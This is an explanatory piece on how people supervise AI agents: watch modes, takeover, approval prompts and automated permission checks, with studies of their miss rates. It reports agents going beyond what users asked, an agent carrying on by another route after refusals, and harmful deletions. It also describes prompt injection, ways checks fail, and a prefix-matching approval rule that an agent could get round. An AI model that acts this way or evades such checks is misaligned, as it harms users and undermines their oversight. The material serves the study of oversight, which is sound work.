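Driving a partly automated car is closer to supervising an agent, because the driver watches a system act and must take over when it makes a mistake. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning (Space Daily, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018), and they reacted more slowly. They also found the job demanding and stressful, though they had no driving to do.

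A second simulator study from the same group involved 60 licensed drivers. They did not need the steering wheel or pedals and only had to watch the road, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). They had to look for cars that had stopped dangerously at junctions and ignore those that had stopped safely. Their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes, according to New Atlas.

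The researchers explained this decline differently. Patricia DeLucia told New Atlas that people probably get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. Eric Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that the high demands on attention caused the decline. Giving drivers more to do might help if they are complacent, but it would make things worse if they are overloaded.

Other driving studies suggest that having too little to do is often the problem. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on partly automated driving. They found that drivers generally reacted more slowly to emergencies, such as a parked van pulling out in front of them, than when they drove by hand. Drivers were also slower when the car handled both steering and speed than when it handled only one. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During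 Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, found that drivers' vigilance declined more over time when the car was automated than when they drove it themselves.

The results vary, though. In two studies that McWilliams and Ward cite, drivers watching for red cars or a particular billboard did not become significantly slower to respond over the drive, but other measures in the same studies suggested a decline. A third study, with 30 people and two emergencies per drive, found no significant difference between automated and manual driving, but it may have been too small to detect one.

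Real roads also differ from the simulator. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one car on public roads in which the driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is once every two and a half to four hours, so the driver would usually not have to act during a 40-minute drive. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic laboratory tasks and the tasks in published driving studies. A figure such as 30% therefore applies to one simulator task and cannot be used to predict how well people watch a real car, let alone an AI agent.

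### Taking over after a long watch

A person supervising a system live has to notice problems and may then have to do the work herself. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes taking over harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, usually watching the machine and dealing with its failures. But people lose skills they don't practise. An operator who has only watched for a year may be a beginner again when she has to take over, and by then something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

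Bainbridge also pointed out that a company often installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator. The operator then has to judge decisions that she could not have made as well herself. At the shop, this matters more for changes to the website's code than for refunds, which the owner understands better than the agent does. The same worry about lost skill applies to people who oversee AI for many years.

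Even a skilled person needs time to learn what a system is doing before taking control of it. Bainbridge noted that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its behavior, but someone who takes over from a failing machine doesn't have that time.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. People chose driving routes with help from a computer system whose share of the work varied by condition. When the system failed, those who had been relying on it took longer to decide for themselves, and the delay was longest after full automation. They had perceived the relevant information about as well as people who worked by hand, but they understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the likely cause was the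 move from active to passive processing.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues report in *Automation Aftereffects* that people in driving simulators drive worse after a period of automation, responding late and swerving more aggressively to avoid obstacles. The effects seem stronger after longer periods.

A live watcher's response time therefore includes the time needed to understand what is happening. Stopping the agent requires much less understanding than finishing its task, which is one more reason to stop it first, as Knight Capital's staff should have done.

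### Reading an agent's trace

Participants in nearly all these experiments were told exactly what to look for, an advantage that an agent's overseer rarely has. The owner may see $180 clearly on her screen, but she can only tell that it is wrong if she knows that one $18 mug broke. If she doesn't, her sensitivity to that mistake is close to zero from the first minute, and a break will not improve it. To catch it, she has to read the trace, understand it and compare it with something else.

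In the closest laboratory work, people judge meaning rather than brightness or movement, and the results are inconsistent. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four numbers and judged whether these together suggested an attack. Among the 180 people analysed, the share of attacks detected did not clearly fall over 12 minutes. Lapses of attention rose from about 5% to 7% of judgments, but people also got better at estimating the average of the numbers, which seems to have offset part of the loss.

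This is mildly encouraging for someone who reads a trace, but the watch was short and one display in five signalled an attack. Someone overseeing an agent that makes one mistake in 200 actions has far fewer problems to find. Adding up numbers is also much easier than following a long piece of reasoning about a customer's complaint.

Laboratory events usually arrive at a steady rate, while an agent may search for ten minutes and then send six emails in a few seconds. A person watching live would have to be attentive at the right moment, but a reviewer who loses concentration can reread the saved trace. In 1971 Broadbent concluded from the vigilance research that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. This gives after-the-fact review an advantage over watching live, provided there is still time to prevent the harm. A reviewer can still miss an error by skimming, or read a wrong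 answer carefully and believe it.

The research on complacency probably carries over best to AI agents, because most people use an agent so that they can do something else. They face the same conflict as the volunteers who had to steer, manage fuel and check the automation. People who answer a long series of approval prompts also tend to catch fewer mistakes as the series goes on. Ten minutes spent only watching the agent issue the day's refunds is likely to be more useful to the shop owner than a morning of glancing at the screen while packing parcels.

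## Supervising an agent live with watch modes, takeover and interruption

A shop owner who packs parcels while her agent issues refunds will sometimes forget to look at the screen. In January 2025, OpenAI released a browser agent that stopped on certain sites when its user went away. The agent OpenAI offers in late 2026 can keep working after the user closes her computer, and asks for her attention only at particular moments.

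### OpenAI's watch mode

Operator, OpenAI's 2025 agent, had its own browser, viewed web pages through screenshots, and clicked and typed as a person would. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) names email and financial services as sites where the user had to supervise it closely, in what OpenAI called watch mode. There, the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or moved to another page, and she could resume the task when she came back.

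OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the product, shows the warning a user saw on Gmail. The warning suggested enlarging the view of the agent's browser and offered the buttons "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

OpenAI had reason to want a user watching, because the agent made 13 mistakes when OpenAI tested it on 100 typical tasks before adding safeguards. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder on the wrong date, a wrong food order and two cases in which the agent removed labels from many emails at once. OpenAI estimated that confirmation prompts cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but it gave no comparable figure for watch mode.

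When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025, it kept watch mode for high-risk sites such as email. Two months later it made Operator part of a new product, ChatGPT agent, with a stricter rule. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode turned on when the agent was working somewhere sensitive, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the ChatGPT conversation.

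Keeping watch mode on makes sense because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them. An agent that has just read a bank statement could leak it on the next site it visits, even if that site looks harmless. When OpenAI tested the model without its other protections, the model resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out. OpenAI said it might revisit watch mode as its other safeguards improved.

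In October 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* describes the agent as an early experience that might make mistakes on complex work. The agent could use sites where the user was already signed in, though users could run it logged out to prevent this. According to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, it paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching.

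OpenAI soon withdrew both products. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as the browser's last day. OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT agent by September, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose "cloud browser" runs on a remote computer.

The cloud browser's powers grew quickly. In July 2026, the examples in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* were mostly tasks on public websites, such as checking whether a restaurant had a table. By late November, OpenAI was suggesting that users have the browser sign in to a utility account, or reconcile invoices and update their accounting records. OpenAI's instructions don't require the user to watch, and the agent continues if she closes her computer or turns off her phone. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in, or confirmation of an action that would be hard to reverse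 or would commit her to something, such as a payment.

Users can still choose to watch an agent work. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and the agent see the same page, and it advises the user to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong account.

OpenAI has therefore replaced much of this live supervision with approval prompts. Most customers probably want this, since an agent that stops whenever they leave the desk saves them little time. But a prompt before each payment doesn't protect against what the agent does between prompts, such as reading the wrong customer's correspondence.

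### Taking over and handing back

In a takeover, the user temporarily controls the agent's browser herself. Operator asked for this when a task needed a login, payment details or the solution to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. She could also take over at any time. OpenAI said that Operator did not collect or take screenshots of anything she entered during a takeover, and later made a similar promise for ChatGPT agent.

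The cloud browser now handles most logins through a separate form. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, where the model can't see them, and a second model first checks the request for signs of fraud. The user can still take over when the agent gets stuck. The user can also ask to take over, and then receives a link that works on a phone or a computer.

This privacy protection has a drawback for someone correcting a mistake. Suppose the owner takes over because the refund form shows $180, changes the amount to $18 and submits the form herself. OpenAI said that ChatGPT agent would try to continue from the earlier state of the task once it regained control. If it hasn't detected that the refund went through, it might issue another. She should tell it what she did before letting it continue, and check its next step.

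After the takeover ends, the cloud browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires, so a login the owner supervised on Monday may let the agent into the same account on Thursday without her. She can end this access by clearing the site's saved data in the settings.

The controls sometimes fail. In August 2026, a reviewer for the technology site MacStories tried ChatGPT Work's cloud browser and couldn't always take over when prompted. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the interface froze or the login panel didn't appear, and that the feature worked better on an iPhone.

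### What Google and Anthropic leave to the user

Google announced auto browse, an agent in the Chrome browser, in January 2026. The tab it uses glows, and a side panel lists each step, according to 9to5Google (2026). The user has to press the button herself to buy something or publish a post. Google's *The new era of browsing* describes this more loosely, saying that the agent either asks for confirmation or has the user complete the step. The difference matters because a user who has to press "buy" on the shop's own page can at least see the basket.

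Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* also tells users to review the agent's plan before starting the task and to check that the agent has understood their request and personal information. The agent chooses which sites to use and may share that information with them. After the task starts, a notification appears at the top of the browser when the agent needs the user.

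Anthropic relies more on the user's alertness. In its July 2026 guidance for Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets its model operate the browser, Anthropic tells users to stop the task immediately if the model starts discussing unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or requests sensitive information, because these may be signs of prompt injection. The model also takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens the side panel, so users have to keep confidential material off the screen.

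| Product | When a person has to act or be present | What the maker leaves to her |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Throughout work on sensitive sites | Spotting mistakes as they happen |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | At sign-in, at consequential actions and when the agent is stuck | Checking web addresses, confirmation requests and results |
| Chrome auto browse, 2026 | At the start and at sensitive steps | Checking the plan and completing some purchases and posts |
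| Claude in Chrome, July 2026 | When something looks suspicious | Recognising an attack and hiding private information |

Recognising an attack is the hardest of these duties. An agent that opens a strange website is easy to notice, but an injected instruction might only change the account number on an invoice. The screen would look normal to anyone who didn't know the right number.

### Presence and attention

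An open page and recent activity show that somebody is probably at the computer, but not that she is reading. The owner could meet watch mode's requirements while talking to a supplier on the phone by nudging the mouse now and then. A user who reads a long page carefully without touching anything, however, might count as inactive.

Even someone who is honestly watching may miss more as time goes on, as people in the driving simulators did.

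Being present mainly shortens the time a person takes to respond. If the owner is at her desk when she notices a wrong refund, she can press stop within a few seconds, but from the storeroom it might take her a minute. Whether she notices it sooner depends on what she is doing at the desk. A presence check also keeps the agent from working through her mailbox while she is at lunch, which limits how many mistakes can pile up before anybody sees the first. A presence check would probably have made no difference to the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

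A company that adopts such a mode should be careful about what it infers from the records. A record that an employee was at the screen for two hours is weak evidence that she checked 300 actions, and it would be unfair to treat her as having accepted each one.

### An experiment on watching an agent

Websites often use manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or a hard-to-find "no" option. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites modelled on familiar shopping, social media and video sites, each with one such trick. They compared people who used the sites themselves with people who supervised Operator.

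The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and eight as supervisors, in a varied order, and did not know that the study was about manipulation. As supervisors, they watched a recording of Operator at work, which they could pause, let play to signal approval, or skip to signal disagreement.

Tang and colleagues' figures show that people were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising an agent in ten of 16 tasks, although they report an improvement in 14. In four of the other tasks everyone avoided the trick either way, and in two the supervisors did slightly worse. The largest gain was on boxes ticked in advance, where the share of people who avoided the trick rose from 33% to 80%. For misleading wording it rose from 46% to 82%. But only a third of supervisors found information that the site had disguised, and only a quarter avoided registering for an account they didn't need,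 compared with 40% of people working alone.

About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by nine percentage points. The small differences therefore mean little, but the gain on ticked boxes is large enough to take seriously.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from watching, because the study compared a person alone with a person plus an agent, and Operator was the most cautious of the six agents tested. In an earlier part of the study, Operator ran without a supervisor and avoided 11 of the tricks, stopping to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervisors did worst on those five, avoiding each between 25% and 82% of the time, compared with at least 91% for each of the rest. Operator therefore seems to have provided much of the protection, and people did worst where it left the decision to them.

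Supervisors also often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task counted as avoiding the trick, even if the supervisor hadn't noticed it. Giving up may well be the right choice for a purchase on a dubious website, but an owner who gives up on every odd-looking refund won't get through her email.

Supervision also had drawbacks. The agent's written plan was in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. Participants also tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Supervisors reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

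A real agent would probably have been harder to supervise, because it wouldn't always wait while someone thought about its last step. The sessions lasted about an hour in total, so the experiment shows little about how people watch an agent all morning. It does support Tang and colleagues' recommendation to put the reason for an action next to the action.

### How experienced users supervise

Most of the evidence on everyday supervision comes from programming. Anthropic examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default the agent asks permission before each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

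Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. If so, the higher interruption rate may reflect active monitoring by people who have learned when to intervene.

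The same figures could also mean that experienced users have more to correct. They may give the agent harder jobs, and without approval prompts they interrupt some errors that they would otherwise have refused beforehand. The interruption rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Suppose new users' agents go wrong in 10% of turns and the users interrupt half of those, which gives the 5% rate. Experienced users would reach 9% if their agents went wrong just as often and they interrupted 90% of the errors, or if they still interrupted only half but their agents went wrong in 18% of turns.

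Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff intervened less even though they were presumably gaining experience, which suggests that interruptions depend a good deal on how often the agent needs help. Still, the user data are evidence against the worry that people who turn off approvals stop supervising altogether. Judging how well they supervise would require counting the errors they let through.

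For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about supervision. Of these, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary, 52.3% said they checked the result at the end, and half said they set limits beforehand. But 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

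At least ten people must have said both that they interrupt the agent and that they let it run with little monitoring, which is reasonable if they interrupt it on a database and let it run on a set of tests. Most respondents (70.1%) did say they monitored the agent more closely when the work was important or risky. About a third monitored it less once it had proved reliable, the habit that caused problems in the complacency experiments.

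Time pressure can keep people from checking an agent's work even when they intend to. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver, they would read nothing, test whether the program worked and ship it. People are therefore likely to watch least on the days when they hand over the most work. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, so the 40.2% figure may well be too low and shouldn't be taken to represent users in general.

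### Running a live watch

Live watching suits short stretches of work in which a mistake takes at least several seconds to do harm. An owner can arrange her agent's work into such stretches. For example, the agent could draft refunds all morning and submit them between 11:00 and 11:10, while she watches and does nothing else.

She should have the agent's live page on the screen, large enough to read, with the customer's order next to it. If she wants to check the written plan to see why the agent chose an amount, she can pause the agent first, which avoids the switching that made people miss actions in the experiment. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, guidance for letting its coding agent operate Mac applications, recommends giving the agent one application or task at a time and closing sensitive programs that the task doesn't need. It also tells users to stay present for anything involving accounts,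 payments or passwords.

Ten minutes is a sensible length for a shift watching an agent, and 15 is a reasonable maximum, given how early attention declined in many laboratory tasks. Nobody has established the right length for agents. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a short shift can cover several ordinary jobs. The longest 0.1% last more than 45 minutes, so a job of that length needs to be broken up or supervised some other way. When the shift ends, the owner should hand over to someone else, pause the agent or restrict it to reading and drafting.

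She should decide beforehand what will make her stop the agent. For refunds, she might stop it if it selects the wrong customer, enters an amount above the price of the damaged item, or opens any website other than the payment company's.

Refusing an action or closing the laptop may not stop an agent. After a refusal, the agent may only look for another route. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits. Closing the laptop may halt an agent that runs on it, but OpenAI's cloud browser will keep going. The owner therefore needs a second way to stop the agent, one that doesn't depend on the agent's own interface, such as revoking its access from the payment company's website.

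She can test all this in about a quarter of an hour, using a copy of the shop's system with no real customers or money:

1. Ask the agent to create 20 numbered drafts, one at a time.
2. After the fifth, press stop, using the device she will have with her during a real watch.
3. Count the drafts that still appear, and look again five minutes later in case a background task has continued.
4. Restart the agent, take over, edit one draft by hand and hand control back. See whether the agent keeps the edit, overwrites it or repeats the work.
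5. While the agent is working, revoke its access by the second method and check that no more drafts appear.

If the agent makes a draft every three seconds and four more appear after the supervisor presses stop, the stop takes about 12 seconds to work. She also needs time to notice a mistake and reach the button. If the agent normally submits a refund five seconds after filling in the form, she can't stop it in time, so the refund needs a check before the agent submits it. She should repeat the test whenever the product changes.

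## Approving actions one by one or leaving the check to software

With an approval prompt, the shop owner can pack parcels without watching the agent, because no refund goes out until she answers. But every request takes some of her attention, including the many that turn out to be fine. If reading each one properly takes 20 seconds, 50 requests a day take about 17 minutes, plus whatever time she loses to the interruptions. She could get through them much faster by clicking "allow" without reading.

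### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without really reading them, which people develop after seeing many that were harmless. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

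Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way, with 70% doing so often, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems and face more prompts.

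Some users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the user saw a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user asked to approve "python3 setup.py" can see that a script will run but not what it contains.

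### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous request among routine ones. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

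Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reported that the software blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused only six that the software allowed.

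| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the software both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The tester therefore adds about half a percentage point to what the software catches. If testers and software had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the software missed. They caught six, which suggests that those commands were harder for people to catch too.

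Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured by comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic was testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. A developer whose customers' data is at stake would probably read more closely. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't use signal detection theory to work out whether they failed to recognise the danger or just didn't want to interrupt the work.

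Even so, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the entire gap of 75 percentage points. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that software is a better safeguard than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

People do better with fewer requests that they can understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. The group blocked those seven 60% of the time and approved the actions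 that the task required 94% of the time.

This was a much easier job than the one Anthropic's testers had, because participants had nothing else to do and more than a third of the requests were out of bounds. Some of the approvals were also reasonable. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, an unrequested step that few people would object to.

### Why people reject plans but not commands

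Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. But when the agent shows them a plan before starting work, they reject it 39% of the time.

The 97% approval rate and the testers' results together suggest that many users approve commands without considering them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are routine. If only one in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

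Part of the difference is that a plan contains more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the ways agents ask for approval and found that plans and line-by-line comparisons of file changes gave users the most information. It also found that most prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. A shop owner can judge a plan to refund every customer whose parcel arrived late, but probably not the database command that carries it out.

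The user reviews a plan once, before the agent has done anything, so changing it is easy. The agent asks for approval of commands dozens of times while it works, and refusing one holds up the rest of the work.

People also seem to step in more often to steer an agent than to prevent damage. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So many of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted, and the 39% doesn't show how often users caught a dangerous plan. Approving a plan also doesn't settle every step. A user might approve "Tidy up old customer records" and then disagree with the agent about which records are old.

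### How an automated check works

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a preview for business teams. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and a later version made it the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's documentation describe what happens when the agent proposes an action:

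1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It refuses anything she has forbidden and shows a prompt for anything she has said she wants to approve.
2. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project, which she can review later.
3. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to a second AI model. This model reads what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something, and it doesn't see the results that tools returned, which might contain planted instructions.
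4. The model gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, it considers the case again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The default rules block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, use code or passwords the agent has no reason to trust, or skip the usual checks on shared systems. The user can override many of these blocks, but only by naming the action. For instance, a request to clean up a project doesn't allow the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

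Among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second look reduced that to 0.4%. But the full process also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

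The check seems to be weakest when instructions are vague, such as "sort out the old orders." Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on requests that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear, and found many more misses than Anthropic had reported. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) puts the miss rate in outside testing as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions falling outside what the second model checks. Those requests were much harder than everyday ones, so a typical user should not expect a miss rate of 81%.

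OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. Codex can act freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Of the seven it refused, the agent found a safer way to do four and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so the user answered three prompts instead of 720.

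This measures how much work the check saves, but not whether all 713 approvals were right. In a separate test on invented cases of an agent overstepping, the reviewer refused 90.3% of them.

Both companies' checks can have trouble with a command whose effect depends on something they haven't read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which programmers use to delete temporary files. Each project defines the command for itself, so in some projects it might delete the program's source code instead. A person reading the prompt has the same problem. One remedy is to run the command on a copy first and judge it by what it changed.

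### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in actual use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. An AI model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as serious harm. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

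This fits with the study of testers, but users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. Those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. They may also have been more cautious, which would make it look better than it is.

Looking only at flagged sessions could also distort the result. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each contain serious harm. Suppose also that the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would then be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe. Auto mode might well have more harmless flagged sessions if dangerous attempts raise a flag even when the software blocks them. A fair test would assign the mode at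 random and count harm across all sessions.

### When more prompts catch less harm

If every prompt uses up some attention, asking about more actions could make a reviewer worse at catching the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests, where C is her capacity. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action on request number n is

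r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2

With a capacity of 25, she catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and ten of them, spread evenly through the day, are dangerous. If a reviewer has to approve all 100, she catches between five and six of the dangerous ones. Now suppose software ranks the actions by risk and sends her only the top 30, which include eight of the dangerous ones. She catches nearly all eight. The two that the software let through cause harm, but she stops more dangerous actions than before with fewer than a third of the prompts.

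This depends on how good the ranking is. If the top 30 include only five of the dangerous actions, she stops about five, and would have done slightly better reviewing every action herself.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions of a coding agent, with risk scores from simple rules and an AI model.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
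|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even at the best setting, the software sends her most of the actions. The set of actions was deliberately difficult, with two thirds labelled dangerous, and the software wasn't good at picking those out. An ordinary day's work contains far fewer dangerous actions, so the best setting there would probably send her a much smaller share.

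These results come from a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way and says the result follows directly from that assumption. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. If people miss that much from the start, sparing their attention can bring only a limited improvement.

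Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. A second group of 35 people set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 in the group that saw every action. When a prompt showed them an action beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Overall, they blocked 40% of these actions, compared with 60% in the other group.

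Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't refute the model. One possible explanation is that people who had set their own rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Assignment to the groups also wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

For each kind of action, the owner should decide beforehand which requests she would refuse. If she would refuse all of them, she should block the action rather than ask to review it. If she would allow nearly all of them and can easily reverse a mistake, she can let the agent go ahead and review a few of the actions later. The people in Yan's experiment chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of the requests they saw.

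Approval prompts are most useful for actions that are hard to undo and depend on information the user has but the software doesn't. An automated check can compare a refund with the price of the item, but it can't account for the user having promised a wholesale customer $600 over the phone.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs with agents. By default, the agent edits files in the user's project folders without asking. It asks before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because such a change could loosen the agent's own permissions. It also asks before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

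The owner should test such rules before relying on them. In Claude Code, a user can require an approval prompt whenever the agent uploads code with the command "git push". But Anthropic warns that the rule only matches commands that begin with those words, so the agent can upload code without a prompt if it writes the command slightly differently. A limit set in the payment company's system is harder to get around than a rule that matches certain words.

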